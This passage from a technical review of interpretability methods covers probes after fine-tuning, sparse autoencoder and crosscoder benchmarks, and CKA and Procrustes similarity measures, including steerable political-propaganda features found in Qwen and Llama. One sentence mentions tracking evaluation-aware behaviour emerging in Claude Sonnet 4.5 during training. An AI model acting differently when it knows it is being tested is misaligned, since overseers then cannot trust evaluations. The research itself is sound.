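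The experiments on the grammar-trained network varied three things. The sampling prior, which is the share of pretraining counting prompts that required counting b's, was 0.1%, 10% or 30%. The correlation held in 0%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the fine-tuning strings. The main fine-tuning learning rates were 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶, compared with a peak of 10⁻³ in pretraining. With the lowest prior, the network could barely count b's when fine-tuning began, so the shortcut was the easiest solution to learn.

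### Low accuracy on a skill that survives

The table gives the accuracy with the lowest prior and the correlation in every fine-tuning string:

| | Before fine-tuning | After, rate 10⁻⁵ | After, rate 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting a, correlation absent | 100% | 17.5% | 2.3% |
| Counting b, correlation absent | 27.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Counting b, correlation present | – | 100% | 99.9% |

The network's results at the lower rate are roughly what it would produce if it always answered with the number of a's plus one. To do that, it must still count the a's, even though it has lost its old skill as measured by accuracy.

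Jain and colleagues checked this by using a new linear probe for each of the six blocks to read the number of a's from the activations at the answer position. They used strings without the correlation because on correlated strings a probe could get the number of a's by subtracting one from the number of b's. In most settings the probes read the number of a's about as well as before fine-tuning. They did worse only with the lowest prior and the higher learning rate.

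They also deleted neurons, scoring each one by multiplying its weights by the gradient of the old task's loss, which estimates how much removing it would help on that task. After fine-tuning at the lower rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's, and accuracy on b's fell. In the compiled network, deleting a single weight raised accuracy on a's by more than 60 percentage points. Some gain was expected because the selection used the old task's answers. But deletion only removes computation, and it is hard to see how removing a dozen neurons could create a counting algorithm.

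The compiled network's attention patterns can be read directly. Before fine-tuning, the relevant head attended to the a's. It still did so after fine-tuning at a learning rate of 10⁻³, and at 10⁻² when every training string had the correlation. At 10⁻² without the correlation, it attended to both the a's and the b's.

A second compiled program, which finds the fifth-largest letter in a string, allows a finer test because the location of each step is known. The first block sorts the letters and the last block reads off the fifth. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned this network to find the letter at a different rank. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, only the reading step changed, and the network reached 91% accuracy. At 10⁻³, the sorting step broke down, and accuracy was 29%.

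### Training the old skill back in

The fourth test, reverse fine-tuning, trains the fine-tuned network on its original task again and measures how fast the skill returns. If the old mechanism is still there, relearning the skill should take far fewer steps than learning it from scratch.

When 10% or 30% of the pretraining prompts asked for b, the grammar-trained network counted a's again within 100 to 1,000 steps. With the smallest share of b prompts, it took about 3,000 steps. A network that Jain and colleagues had pretrained to count b's needed about 4,500 steps to learn to count a's, and succeeded only at the higher learning rate.

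The evidence is therefore weakest in the setting that matters most, the lowest prior, where the network relied on the shortcut and the saving was only a third. The comparison network is a demanding baseline because it could already count. But fast relearning shows only that the weights are close to a solution, and a half-destroyed circuit might also recover quickly.

Two variations give further evidence that the skill survived. The first trained the network to give the number of b's when the prompt asked for a's, in a deliberate attempt to remove the skill. The skill came back about as fast, and probes could still read the count. In the second, pretraining used three different tokens to mean "count", and fine-tuning used only one of them. The network failed when asked for a's with that token but answered perfectly with the other two, provided b had been requested often enough in pretraining.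 This second result is the most direct evidence because it needs no interpretability tool.

They also found a case where the skill did not survive. Fine-tuning the compiled counter at a learning rate of 10⁻¹ distorted its attention pattern, and reverse fine-tuning did not revive the old count. This case is useful because a method that always found the old mechanism would be uninformative.

### Stories without twists

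To check their results on something closer to a language model, Jain and colleagues trained transformers with 91 million weights on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Labels on the stories describe features such as dialogue or a plot twist. They then fine-tuned the models in several ways to stop them writing twists, and used reverse fine-tuning to bring the twists back. A control model had never seen a story with a twist. A GPT-3.5 classifier, which was 92% accurate, judged whether each generated story contained one:

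| Steps of reverse fine-tuning | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six models trained to avoid twists | 12–69% | 44–88% | 50–81% | 75–94% |
| Control model | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The six models recovered faster than the control, but some had hardly stopped writing twists. The fairest comparison is between the control and the two models that also started at 12%. After 30 steps, those two were at 56% and 44%, while the control was at 31%. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of a sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on about 16 stories, so these gaps could easily be noise. The loss on stories with twists is better evidence. It fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control never reached.

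The probes in this experiment detected whether a story contained a twist, and fine-tuning barely reduced their accuracy. The control model provides a useful lower bound, which most probing studies of fine-tuning would benefit from. Jain and colleagues argue that a model must be able to recognise a twist to write one, so their probes show that a prerequisite for writing twists survived fine-tuning, but not that the writing skill itself did.

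### Where later work agrees and disagrees

Later summaries mostly accept the wrapper account. The survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites evidence that fine-tuning mainly strengthens existing circuits and can mask skills in ways that are easy to reverse. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a similar view as dominant, namely that fine-tuning on example answers mostly brings out abilities a model already has. *TuCo* (2025) accepts the finding but points out that Jain and colleagues had to analyse each model by hand, and proposes an automatic measure of how much fine-tuning contributes to a response. These passages report no new tests of the counters.

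Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, object that earlier studies used tasks the model could already do. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B, a language model with 1.4 billion weights, on arithmetic tasks it initially did poorly. At each checkpoint, they scored the model's connections with EAP-IG and kept the top 5% as the circuit. Between checkpoints, the share of connections that changed was two to three times the share of components that changed. They conclude that fine-tuning rewires the circuit rather than only adding a few components to it.

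The ratio is weaker evidence than it seems. A component stays in a circuit as long as one of its connections does, so connections should change more than components even by chance. A connection also drops out whenever others overtake it in the ranking. The missing control is to run EAP-IG twice on one checkpoint with different examples.

The two results also conflict less than they appear to. In Jain and colleagues' low-prior network, fine-tuning on uncorrelated strings at a rate of 10⁻⁵ raised accuracy on b's from 27% to 99.8%. Accuracy on a's fell to 10%, and the probes also recovered less of the old count. This setting is the closest to that of Wang and colleagues, in which the model cannot yet do the new task and has no shortcut to it. Whether fine-tuning preserves the old mechanism seems to depend on the learning rate and on whether the old mechanism helps with the new task.

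### A readable count may be unused

The counter experiments give only partial ground truth. The starting mechanism is known, exactly in the compiled network and roughly in the grammar-trained one, but Jain and colleagues inferred the final mechanism from probes, deletion, attention and relearning. They used several tools because each has known weaknesses, and the agreement among the results makes the wrapper account plausible. But using this result to show that probes work would be circular, since probes helped to establish it.

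Barez and colleagues' warning that a network may not use what a probe reads also applies here. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help. Probes still read the tense of new sentences with 78 to 83% accuracy, where chance was 50%, about the same as in networks trained on mixed tenses. Most of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors. With random initial vectors, accuracy in ordinary training fell to 60–63%. A fine-tuned counter likewise starts with all its pretrained weights, so the old count could persist even if the network no longer uses it.

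Unused information does not always persist, however. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, studied three tasks whose hidden state is known at every position:

- parity: whether the number of ones so far is odd;
- Dyck brackets: how many brackets are currently open, up to ten;
- S₃: the order of three objects, as each token either swaps the first two or rotates all three.

Jiang trained some transformers to predict bracket depth (1, 2, 1, 2 for the string `([](`) and others to predict the type of the innermost open bracket. A probe for bracket type was 96% accurate in the third layer of the type-trained networks, but only 54% accurate in the depth-trained ones, where chance was 50%. In another experiment, networks learned only a two-class version of the bracket type, but probes recovered the full four-class version with up to 59% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance. So a tester can't assume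 that unused information disappears, or that it stays.

### Fixed and refitted probes

A researcher who follows a quantity through training can reuse one probe at every checkpoint (a fixed probe) or train a new one each time (a refitted probe). Only the fixed probe raises a false alarm on the rotation control, where the quantity merely moves to a new direction. But a refitted probe may miss a real change of mechanism because the old quantity is still readable somewhere. Running both narrows down the explanation:

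| Fixed probe | Refitted probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | The network stores the quantity as before, but may not use it |
| Inaccurate | Accurate | The quantity has moved, through harmless drift or a real change |
| Inaccurate | Inaccurate | A linear probe can no longer read the quantity |

Jain and colleagues trained a separate probe for each network. This is the right way to test whether information survives, but it makes researchers more likely to conclude that little has changed.

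Refitted probes can also show when a quantity becomes readable. In one training run on parity, Jiang found that probe accuracy at the last layer of a Mamba network (an alternative to the transformer that carries a running state along the sequence) rose from below 60% to above 99% in about 1,500 steps. In a transformer, the rise took many thousands of steps. For bracket depth, probes on the transformer were nearly perfect at the first checkpoint, step 195. Depth is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, so almost any representation of the input makes it readable. A depth probe would therefore be a poor way to tell when a transition happened in that network.

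Comparisons between checkpoints also need to account for how well each network has learned the task. In two models with 1.4 billion weights, a probe for the bracket type was near chance in one and 81% accurate in the other. One model had learned the task less well, which made the gap look like a difference between architectures. When Jiang compared them at the first checkpoint where each reached a set accuracy on the task, and again at the end of training, the probe's accuracy was between 84 and 87% in both models both times.

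### Control labels

A powerful probe may learn to solve the task itself. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this by training the same probe on control labels that have no real connection to the input. If the probe does well on those too, its accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about the network.

Jiang made control labels by giving each string the full sequence of answers from another string. On these labels the probes scored 50% on parity, 24% on bracket depth and 18% on S₃, which is what position in the string alone would give. (The depth baseline is 24% rather than 1 in 11 because only a few of the 11 possible depths can occur at the start of a string.) With the real labels, probes on the best layers scored 94–100%, so they were reading more than position from the activations.

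A probe that passes this check could still be reading a leftover count that no later layer uses.

### Deleting what a probe reads

To test whether a network uses the information a probe finds, researchers often delete the probe's direction from the activations and measure how much the network's accuracy falls. Jiang found that this does not show whether the information is necessary, because the information usually survives the deletion.

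Suppose a network stores a yes-or-no value y twice, so its activations are (y, y), and a probe reads the first number. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second number. If the next layer also reads y from the second number, the network's accuracy doesn't change, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network does not need y.

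Jiang trained five kinds of network on the three tasks, with four random seeds each. After Jiang deleted one direction, the accuracy of a newly trained probe was within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 cases. For parity in a Mamba network, for example, accuracy went from 0.987 to 0.988.

A more thorough method repeats the step. It trains a probe, deletes its direction, trains another on what is left, and continues until no linear probe beats chance or until it has deleted 100 of the 128 available directions. Deleting that many directions can damage a network whatever they contain, so Jiang also deleted an equal number of random ones. The table gives the share of above-chance accuracy that the network lost:

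| Task and network | Directions found by probes | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| S₃, transformer | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Bracket depth, transformer, 32 directions only | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Parity, Mamba | 0.46 | 0.00 |

On parity and S₃, deleting a single direction reduced performance by at most 4.9%, so this simple test would have missed a dependence that the thorough one found. An appendix gives much larger single-direction losses on parity, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, which don't fit this figure. The finding that new probes recover does not depend on it. Mamba's result on parity varied widely between seeds. In one seed, the network still solved the task after the method removed every linear trace of parity from the layer, either because it stored parity nonlinearly or because it did not need parity there.

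Bracket depth is harder to test. The method reached its limit of 100 directions in every network, and deleting 100 random directions removed 59% of the transformer's above-chance accuracy. Comparing 32 of the method's directions with 32 random ones avoids most of this damage, but probes can probably still decode some of the depth after only 32 are deleted.

The same method could test the wrapper account. If the fine-tuned counter answers with the number of a's plus one, deleting everything that linear probes can read about the number of a's should make its answers about b's wrong. If the old count is still present but no longer used, the answers should stay accurate. The tester would have to train the probes on strings without the planted correlation, because on correlated strings the two counts differ by a constant, so deleting one would delete the other.

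## Feature dictionaries tested on known features

Unlike a probe, a feature dictionary could reveal an algorithm that nobody expected, but only if its directions are the ones the network uses. To test how well dictionaries recover the true directions, researchers can use artificial activations built from features they chose.

### What a sparse autoencoder minimises

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. Its encoder turns a vector of activations x into coefficients f = σ(W(x − b) + c), where W is a matrix of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and σ sets most of the results to zero. Its decoder uses them as the weights in the sum of features described earlier, which gives the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises

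‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(f) + α·A

The first term is the reconstruction error. S(f) penalises nonzero coefficients, and A is an auxiliary term that revives features that have stopped firing. (A feature fires on an input when its coefficient is above zero.) The common types differ mainly in how they limit the number of firing features:

| Type | How it limits firing |
|---|---|
| Standard (L1) | Penalises the sum of the coefficients |
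| TopK | Keeps the k largest coefficients for each input |
| BatchTopK | Keeps the largest coefficients across a batch, so that inputs average k |
| JumpReLU | Learns a threshold for each feature and sets anything below it to zero |
| Matryoshka | Works like BatchTopK, but must also rebuild x from only the first 128 features, the first 512 and so on |
| Matching Pursuit | Picks k features one after another, each time the one that best fits what is still missing |

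None of these losses includes the true features. Researchers hope that minimizing the loss will recover them, but this can fail even in a small example. Suppose a network stores "animal" and "dog" in perpendicular directions of length 1, and "dog" occurs in half of the inputs that contain "animal" and nowhere else. An autoencoder with room for one feature could choose the "animal" direction. It would miss "dog" half the time, for an average squared error of 0.5. Tilting the direction 32 degrees towards "dog" lowers the error to 0.19, so training would lead to a feature that represents neither concept, which researchers call hedging.

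### How to score recovery

When the true features are known, two scores compare them with the learned ones. The matched cosine similarity (MCC) pairs each learned direction with a different true direction, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity, and reports the average similarity. Suppose the true directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the learned ones are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.96, 0.28). Both learned directions are closer to (1, 0), but only one can be paired with it. The best pairing matches (0.96, 0.28) with (1, 0), for a similarity of 0.96, and (0.8, 0.6) with (0, 1), for 0.6, so the MCC is 0.78.

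The other score, F1, measures whether a learned feature fires on the right inputs. If a true feature fires on 100 inputs and its learned counterpart fires on 120, and 90 of those are correct, the precision is 90/120 = 0.75 and the recall is 90/100 = 0.9. F1 combines them as 2 × 0.75 × 0.9 / (0.75 + 0.9) = 0.82.

On real activations neither score is available, so researchers usually report explained variance, the share of the variation in x that the reconstruction captures.

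### A test with 16,384 planted features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a standard set of artificial activations to make such scores comparable. Each activation is a sum of about 34 planted features, drawn from 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions. With so many directions, the features overlap, and each one's cosine similarity to its closest neighbour is about 0.15 on average. The most common feature fires on about 40% of inputs and the rarest on 0.05%.

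Chanin and Garriga-Alonso added two properties they expect real features to have. Some features fire together more often than by chance. Also, 10,880 of the features form 128 trees, much as "golden retriever" falls under "dog" and "dog" under "animal". Within a tree, a feature can fire only if its parent does, and siblings never fire together.

They recommend dictionaries of 4,096 features, deliberately fewer than the 16,384 planted ones, because language models probably have more features than any dictionary can hold. They trained five types of autoencoder on 200 million activations each, with between 15 and 45 features firing per input and five random seeds per setting:

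| Type | Reconstruction | Recovery of the planted features |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Poor | Best, with F1 peaking at about 0.88 |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU | Intermediate | Intermediate |
| Matching Pursuit | Best | Poor |
| Standard | Poor | Poor |

The ordering stayed mostly the same when the strength of the correlations, the depth of the trees or how often features fire changed. In one exception, the standard type had the best MCC when the strength of each feature varied widely between inputs.

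Even the best dictionary scored well below logistic-regression probes, which reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The probes had an advantage because they received the correct labels and an autoencoder gets none, but their score shows that the activations contained the information the dictionary missed. Letting more dictionary features fire raised recall and lowered precision.

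Matching Pursuit gives the most useful warning, because anyone choosing a dictionary by explained variance would have picked it. Its recovery of the known features got worse as they overlapped more. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap by putting the same features into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit explained more variance, while every other type of dictionary explained less. Matching Pursuit chooses each feature to fit what the previous ones left unexplained, so it can use accidental overlaps between directions to reduce small remaining errors.

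### When the dictionary is large enough

The low scores could be due to the narrow dictionaries, which hedging affects most. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by planting 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions and giving the autoencoders the same number of features. They also gave the autoencoders the correct number of firing features, 20 per input.

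When all features fired equally often, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 planted directions matched a learned direction with a cosine similarity above 0.8. With a more realistic spread of frequencies, all four dictionary types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

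The ranking of types therefore depends on the planted data. Matryoshka did best in one test and was among the types that failed in the other. One likely reason is that the planted features overlap by different amounts. By a rough calculation, the closest neighbour of a random direction among 3,200 in 100 dimensions has a cosine similarity of about 0.36, more than twice the figure in SynthSAEBench. Korznikov and colleagues also planted no trees of features, which suit Matryoshka's design. Nobody knows which test is closer to a language model, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they can't know how many features to plant or how strongly to correlate them.

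For tracking mechanisms across training, the most important failure is that autoencoders miss rare features. A feature used by only one algorithm for a narrow task would rarely fire in a language model, so an autoencoder could miss a change in that algorithm and still explain most of the variance in activations at checkpoints before and after the change.

### Dictionaries that are partly random

Korznikov and colleagues then turned to a real language model, Gemma-2-2B, where the true features are unknown. They compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that kept a part at its random starting values. The frozen-decoder version has random directions throughout, and the frozen-encoder version has random firing patterns apart from its thresholds. A "soft-frozen" decoder may move each direction, but only until its cosine similarity with the starting direction falls to 0.8. If the usual tests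 measure whether a dictionary has found real features, ordinary training should win by a wide margin. The headline results were close:

| Test | Ordinary training | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of a language model's descriptions of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

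These figures somewhat overstate how well the baselines do. The near-ties in reconstruction and editing come from the soft-frozen version, which can still learn a lot because a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a turn of 37 degrees. With one part completely frozen, explained variance fell to about 0.6, and the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.63.

The single-feature detection result is harder to dismiss because, in one setting, a dictionary with completely random directions scored 0.70, the same as the trained one. With 73,728 features to choose from, a few will match almost any concept by luck. A tester searching a large dictionary for a feature that tracks the sorted list in the list task, for example, could also find one by luck. The tester therefore has to search on one set of inputs and score on another, with a random dictionary as a control.

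### Do the standard benchmarks follow true quality?

SAEBench is the usual collection of tests for autoencoders on language models. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked it against SynthSAEBench, where the true quality of a dictionary can be computed. He trained 35 autoencoders of five types and built synthetic versions of three benchmarks. Sparse probing tests how well a few features can detect a concept. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the features that matter most for one class and checks that related classes can still be identified. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on data in which two attributes always occur together, then deletes the features tied to the wrong attribute and measures how much of the bias this removes.

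The table gives the rank correlation between each benchmark's score and the MCC. The correlation is 1 if the benchmark orders the dictionaries correctly and −1 if it reverses their order.

| Benchmark (number of features used) | Fewest | Middle | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

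TPP and SCR are usually run with 10 features. At that setting, a perfect dictionary built from the planted features scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both metrics. Sparse probing follows true quality fairly well, but its scores saturate near the maximum. Probes using 16 features were over 99% accurate for nearly every dictionary, although the dictionaries' MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

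Sparse probing also can't confirm that features have the right directions, which matters for methods that compare checkpoints by those directions. Chanin took a published autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B and shuffled its decoder, so that every feature had another feature's direction. The sparse-probing score went from 0.858 to 0.857, and the score for language-model descriptions stayed at 0.790, because both scores depend only on when features fire.

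The scores are also noisy. On a similar autoencoder for the same layer of the same model, Chanin estimated that two single-run scores for detection from one feature must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap in the random-baseline comparison is only 0.03, so it may reflect the weakness of the test as much as the quality of the autoencoders. Chanin found that the most reliable benchmark was a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of 5, but even that was poor at separating close variants of one type of autoencoder.

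### Two dictionaries of the same network

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) compared autoencoders for ten language models that differed only in their seeds, as in the control described earlier. It ranked the features by how much deleting each one raised the model's loss, and counted a feature as matched if the other dictionary had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

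In five of the models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no match. Of 50 features chosen at random, 19 to 27 would have had no match. A researcher comparing two checkpoints by their most important features could therefore see almost complete turnover in a network that had not changed.

Delisle and Tan trace this to massive activations, a few extremely large values that put 70 to 99.9% of the variance in one direction. The autoencoder must reconstruct that direction and can do so from many different sets of features, so each seed learns a different set. When they removed the direction before training and added it back afterwards, the matched share of the top 50 rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. Even then, only 44 to 68% of features across the whole dictionary had a match, so roughly a third to a half would still seem to have changed.

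The same large values distort explained variance. If one direction accounts for a share w of the variance and the autoencoder reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − w) times the unexplained share of the total. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

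### How a crosscoder compares two networks

A crosscoder learns one list of features for networks A and B, with a direction in each network for every feature, so the features don't need to be matched between networks. For each input, it computes a single coefficient f for each feature from both networks' activations. Training minimises the sum of the two reconstruction errors while limiting how much the features fire.

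Since both networks share the coefficient, the lengths of a feature's two directions show how strongly each network represents it. The relative decoder norm turns them into a number between 0 and 1:

R = ‖dᴬ‖ / (‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖)

A feature whose direction has length 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B has R = 0.9. A feature with lengths of 0.6 and 0.5 has R = 0.55. A common rule treats features with R above 0.8 as exclusive to A, those with R below 0.2 as exclusive to B, and the rest as shared. Under this rule, the first feature is exclusive to A and the second is shared.

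The measure assumes that activations in the two networks have similar sizes. Suppose the activations at a late checkpoint are five times as large as at an early one, and the next layer's weights are one fifth as large to compensate. The computation is the same, but every shared feature has lengths of 1 and 5, so R = 1/6 and the measure classifies them all as exclusive to the late checkpoint. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) prevents this by rescaling both networks' activations to the same typical length before training. Like the rotation control, comparing a network with a rescaled copy of itself would be an easy way to test whether a crosscoder pipeline handles this correctly.

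Crosscoders also favour shared features. Suppose a dictionary has room for one more concept, and two candidates fire equally often with strength 1. The first exists in both networks and the second only in A. Adding the first removes a squared error of 1 from each network's reconstruction, or 2 in total, while adding the second removes only 1. The exclusive concept would have to fire twice as often, or about 1.4 times as strongly, to reduce the error by the same amount. Since dictionaries are probably always too small for a language model, an exclusive concept can easily be left out in favour of a shared one, and the researcher would never see that the networks differ in this way.

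### A test with 102 planted differences

To weaken this pull, Jiralerspong and Bricken designed the dedicated feature crosscoder (DFC), which divides the dictionary in advance into features for A only, features for B only, and shared features. An A-only feature has no direction in B, so B's reconstruction error can't influence it.

They tested the design on artificial activations with 2,048 known concepts in 256 dimensions. About 51 concepts existed only in A, about 51 only in B, and the rest in both. Each pair of activations combined a sparse selection of concepts. For B, they applied one random linear map and a shift to all the concept directions, to imitate a network with a different internal layout. They trained on 800 million such pairs and counted a concept as recovered if its cosine similarity with a learned direction was above 0.8.

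The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or a crosscoder that reserves a tenth of its features for common content. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts, which is likely the case for a language model.

The gain usually came with more false positives. Some were shared concepts that the DFC assigned to only one network, and others matched no concept at all. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that this is a good trade for safety audits, because a person can discard a spurious feature but can't examine one that the tool never reported. The trade is reasonable for a search but bad for a change detector, because a DFC fills its reserved places whether or not the two networks differ. It could therefore return a list of "exclusive" features at every step of training, even for two checkpoints with the same mechanism.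 A tester would need control pairs to learn how long that list normally is, and should treat only a longer list as a sign of change.

All three designs learned the exclusive concepts later in crosscoder training than the shared ones, though the DFC reduced the delay. Stopping that training early can therefore make two checkpoints look more alike than they are. Explained variance would do little to reveal this, because shared features account for most of the reconstruction.

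### Llama and Qwen

Jiralerspong and Bricken next compared two real language models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B from the Chinese company Alibaba. They used 100 million pairs of activations and 131,072 features, and reserved 5% of the features for each model. The true differences between these models are unknown, so the researchers needed another way to judge whether a feature was exclusive to one model.

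They trained a linear map to translate activations from one model to the other without using the crosscoder. They then added a feature's direction to its own model's activations and the translated direction to the other model's, and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate how differently the two models' answers changed, from 1 (nearly identical effects) to 5 (nothing in common). The DFC's exclusive features were concentrated at 5. Many of the standard crosscoder's 500 features with the most extreme values of R for each model scored 1. Even these features had a direction in both models. The longer direction was about eight times the length of the shorter one on the Llama side, where R averaged 0.89, and about five times on the Qwen side, where R averaged 0.17.

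The two designs scored almost identically on the usual measures. Both explained 81.7% of the variance, and their feature descriptions were 87.8% accurate. Such scores don't measure whether a crosscoder finds differences.

One feature reserved for Qwen was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen usually refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but strengthening the feature made it answer with propaganda, and weakening it made it answer more truthfully. One feature reserved for Llama controlled claims of American superiority. The Qwen feature appeared in all five DFCs trained, which differed in seed and in the number of reserved places. The Llama feature appeared in four, and narrower features, such as one for the status of Taiwan, appeared in two or three. If a feature appears at one checkpoint but not the next, the difference could therefore be due to the crosscoder's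 seed.

Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the features marked as exclusive did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and that they had expected the political ones from earlier research. They recommend using the method to suggest what to investigate, then testing those suggestions separately. They use "exclusive" to describe the representation, so Llama may still have learned the concept behind the Qwen feature even though it has no matching direction.

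Their method worked poorly in preliminary tests on a model and its fine-tuned version, where one model's exclusive features mirrored the other's. This is discouraging for work on training, because two checkpoints of one network are much more like a model and its fine-tuned version than like Llama and Qwen.

### From planted features to rebuilt algorithms

SynthSAEBench, the test with 3,200 features and the crosscoder test all plant directions in artificial activations. No network computes anything with those directions, and the directions don't change over time. These tests can show whether a dictionary contains the right features, but a network can also change its algorithm by using the same features differently. For example, if a network switched between Clock and Pizza, a dictionary for the layer that holds the circles that both algorithms use might not change.

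Researchers apply such comparisons to real training. Anthropic, for example, used one to follow how evaluation-aware behaviour emerged while it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the correct answer in that case is unknown.

The crosscoder test makes every concept either fully present or fully absent, which avoids a problem that gradual change would add. Suppose a feature's direction has length 1 at a late checkpoint and length s at an early one. Its R for the late checkpoint is 1/(1 + s), which exceeds 0.8 only if s is below 0.25. The usual rule therefore counts the feature as shared if it has reached a quarter of its final strength by the early checkpoint. A crosscoder that compares each checkpoint with the final one would date the feature to the moment it reaches that level, which could be well before the network relies on it.

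Modular addition would also need a different scoring method, because its known features are circles and a dictionary can describe a circle in several ways. It could use four directions (right, left, up and down) and combine two of them for most points, or it could use 113 directions, one for each number. Both are accurate, so there is no single set of true directions to use in computing the MCC. A tester could instead measure how much of each circle's plane the learned directions cover.

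The planted swap from sorting to counting would be easier to score, because computing F1 requires only a list of the true facts, not their directions. For lists of ten numbers, the sorter has 100 facts of the form "the third entry of the sorted list is 2", and the counter has 100 of the form "three entries are smaller than this one". A crosscoder trained on checkpoints from before and after the swap should mark the sorter's facts as exclusive to the early checkpoint and the counter's as exclusive to the late one.

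In a list that passes the test, every number from 1 to 10 occurs once, so the number of smaller entries is always the entry minus one. A feature for "three entries are smaller" would fire exactly when the input is a 4, and training would not push the crosscoder to separate it from the feature for the number 4, which exists at both checkpoints. The tester would have to train the crosscoder mostly on lists with repeated numbers, where this relationship can fail.

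## Similarity measures tested on networks with known algorithms

A feature dictionary needs a long training run, and two dictionaries of the same network can contain different features. Similarity measures need little or no training, so a researcher can compute them for every pair of checkpoints in a run. However, it is hard to know how much a similarity measure must change to indicate a new mechanism.

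### Two formulas

Let X be the activations of one layer at one checkpoint, with a row for every input and a column for every neuron. Let Y be the same layer's activations on the same inputs at another checkpoint. After subtracting each column's average, linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Each entry of XᵀY measures how closely a neuron at one checkpoint varies with a neuron at the other. CKA is 1 if the two sets of activations differ only by a rotation and an overall scale, and 0 if no neuron in X correlates with any neuron in Y.

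The Procrustes distance is

d(X, Y) = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗

where the starred norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches space along its main axes. The result is the squared difference that remains after the best possible rotation of X. Researchers usually divide X and Y by their norms first, so that the distance runs from 0 to 2.

Some changes leave these scores the same by design. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of such measures, sorts the possible changes into groups, such as reordering the neurons, rotating the activations, or scaling them all by one factor. CKA and the normalised Procrustes distance are unaffected by all three, which is why both pass the rotation control. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older family of measures, finds pairs of directions, one in each network, whose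 activations correlate as strongly as possible, and then averages the correlations. Its scores are unaffected by the same three changes, and also by stretching some directions more than others.

Researchers disagree about whether that last exemption is a good idea. Klabunde and colleagues report the argument in favor, which is that the next layer can undo any such stretching, so the network computes the same thing. The arguments against it are that training is sensitive to stretching and that, when a layer has more neurons than there are inputs, nearly any two sets of activations count as equivalent.

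### A swap that CKA barely registers

Suppose a layer stores two unrelated yes-or-no facts about each input in two perpendicular directions. The squared activations, summed over all inputs, are 99 in the first direction and 1 in the second. The network then changes its mechanism by replacing the second fact with a third, unrelated one stored at the same strength.

The first direction overlaps with itself by 99, and the second has no overlap with its replacement, so the numerator of CKA is 99² = 9,801. Each norm in the denominator is √(99² + 1²), and their product is 9,802, which makes CKA 9,801/9,802, or about 0.9999. The Procrustes distance is 100 + 100 − 2 × 99 = 2 before normalising and 0.02 afterwards, which is 1% of its maximum. But a probe for the second fact falls from perfect accuracy to chance.

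The scores depend on how much of the total activation the replaced direction carries:

| Share of the replaced direction | CKA | Procrustes distance (0 to 2) | Average CCA correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9999 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.988 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

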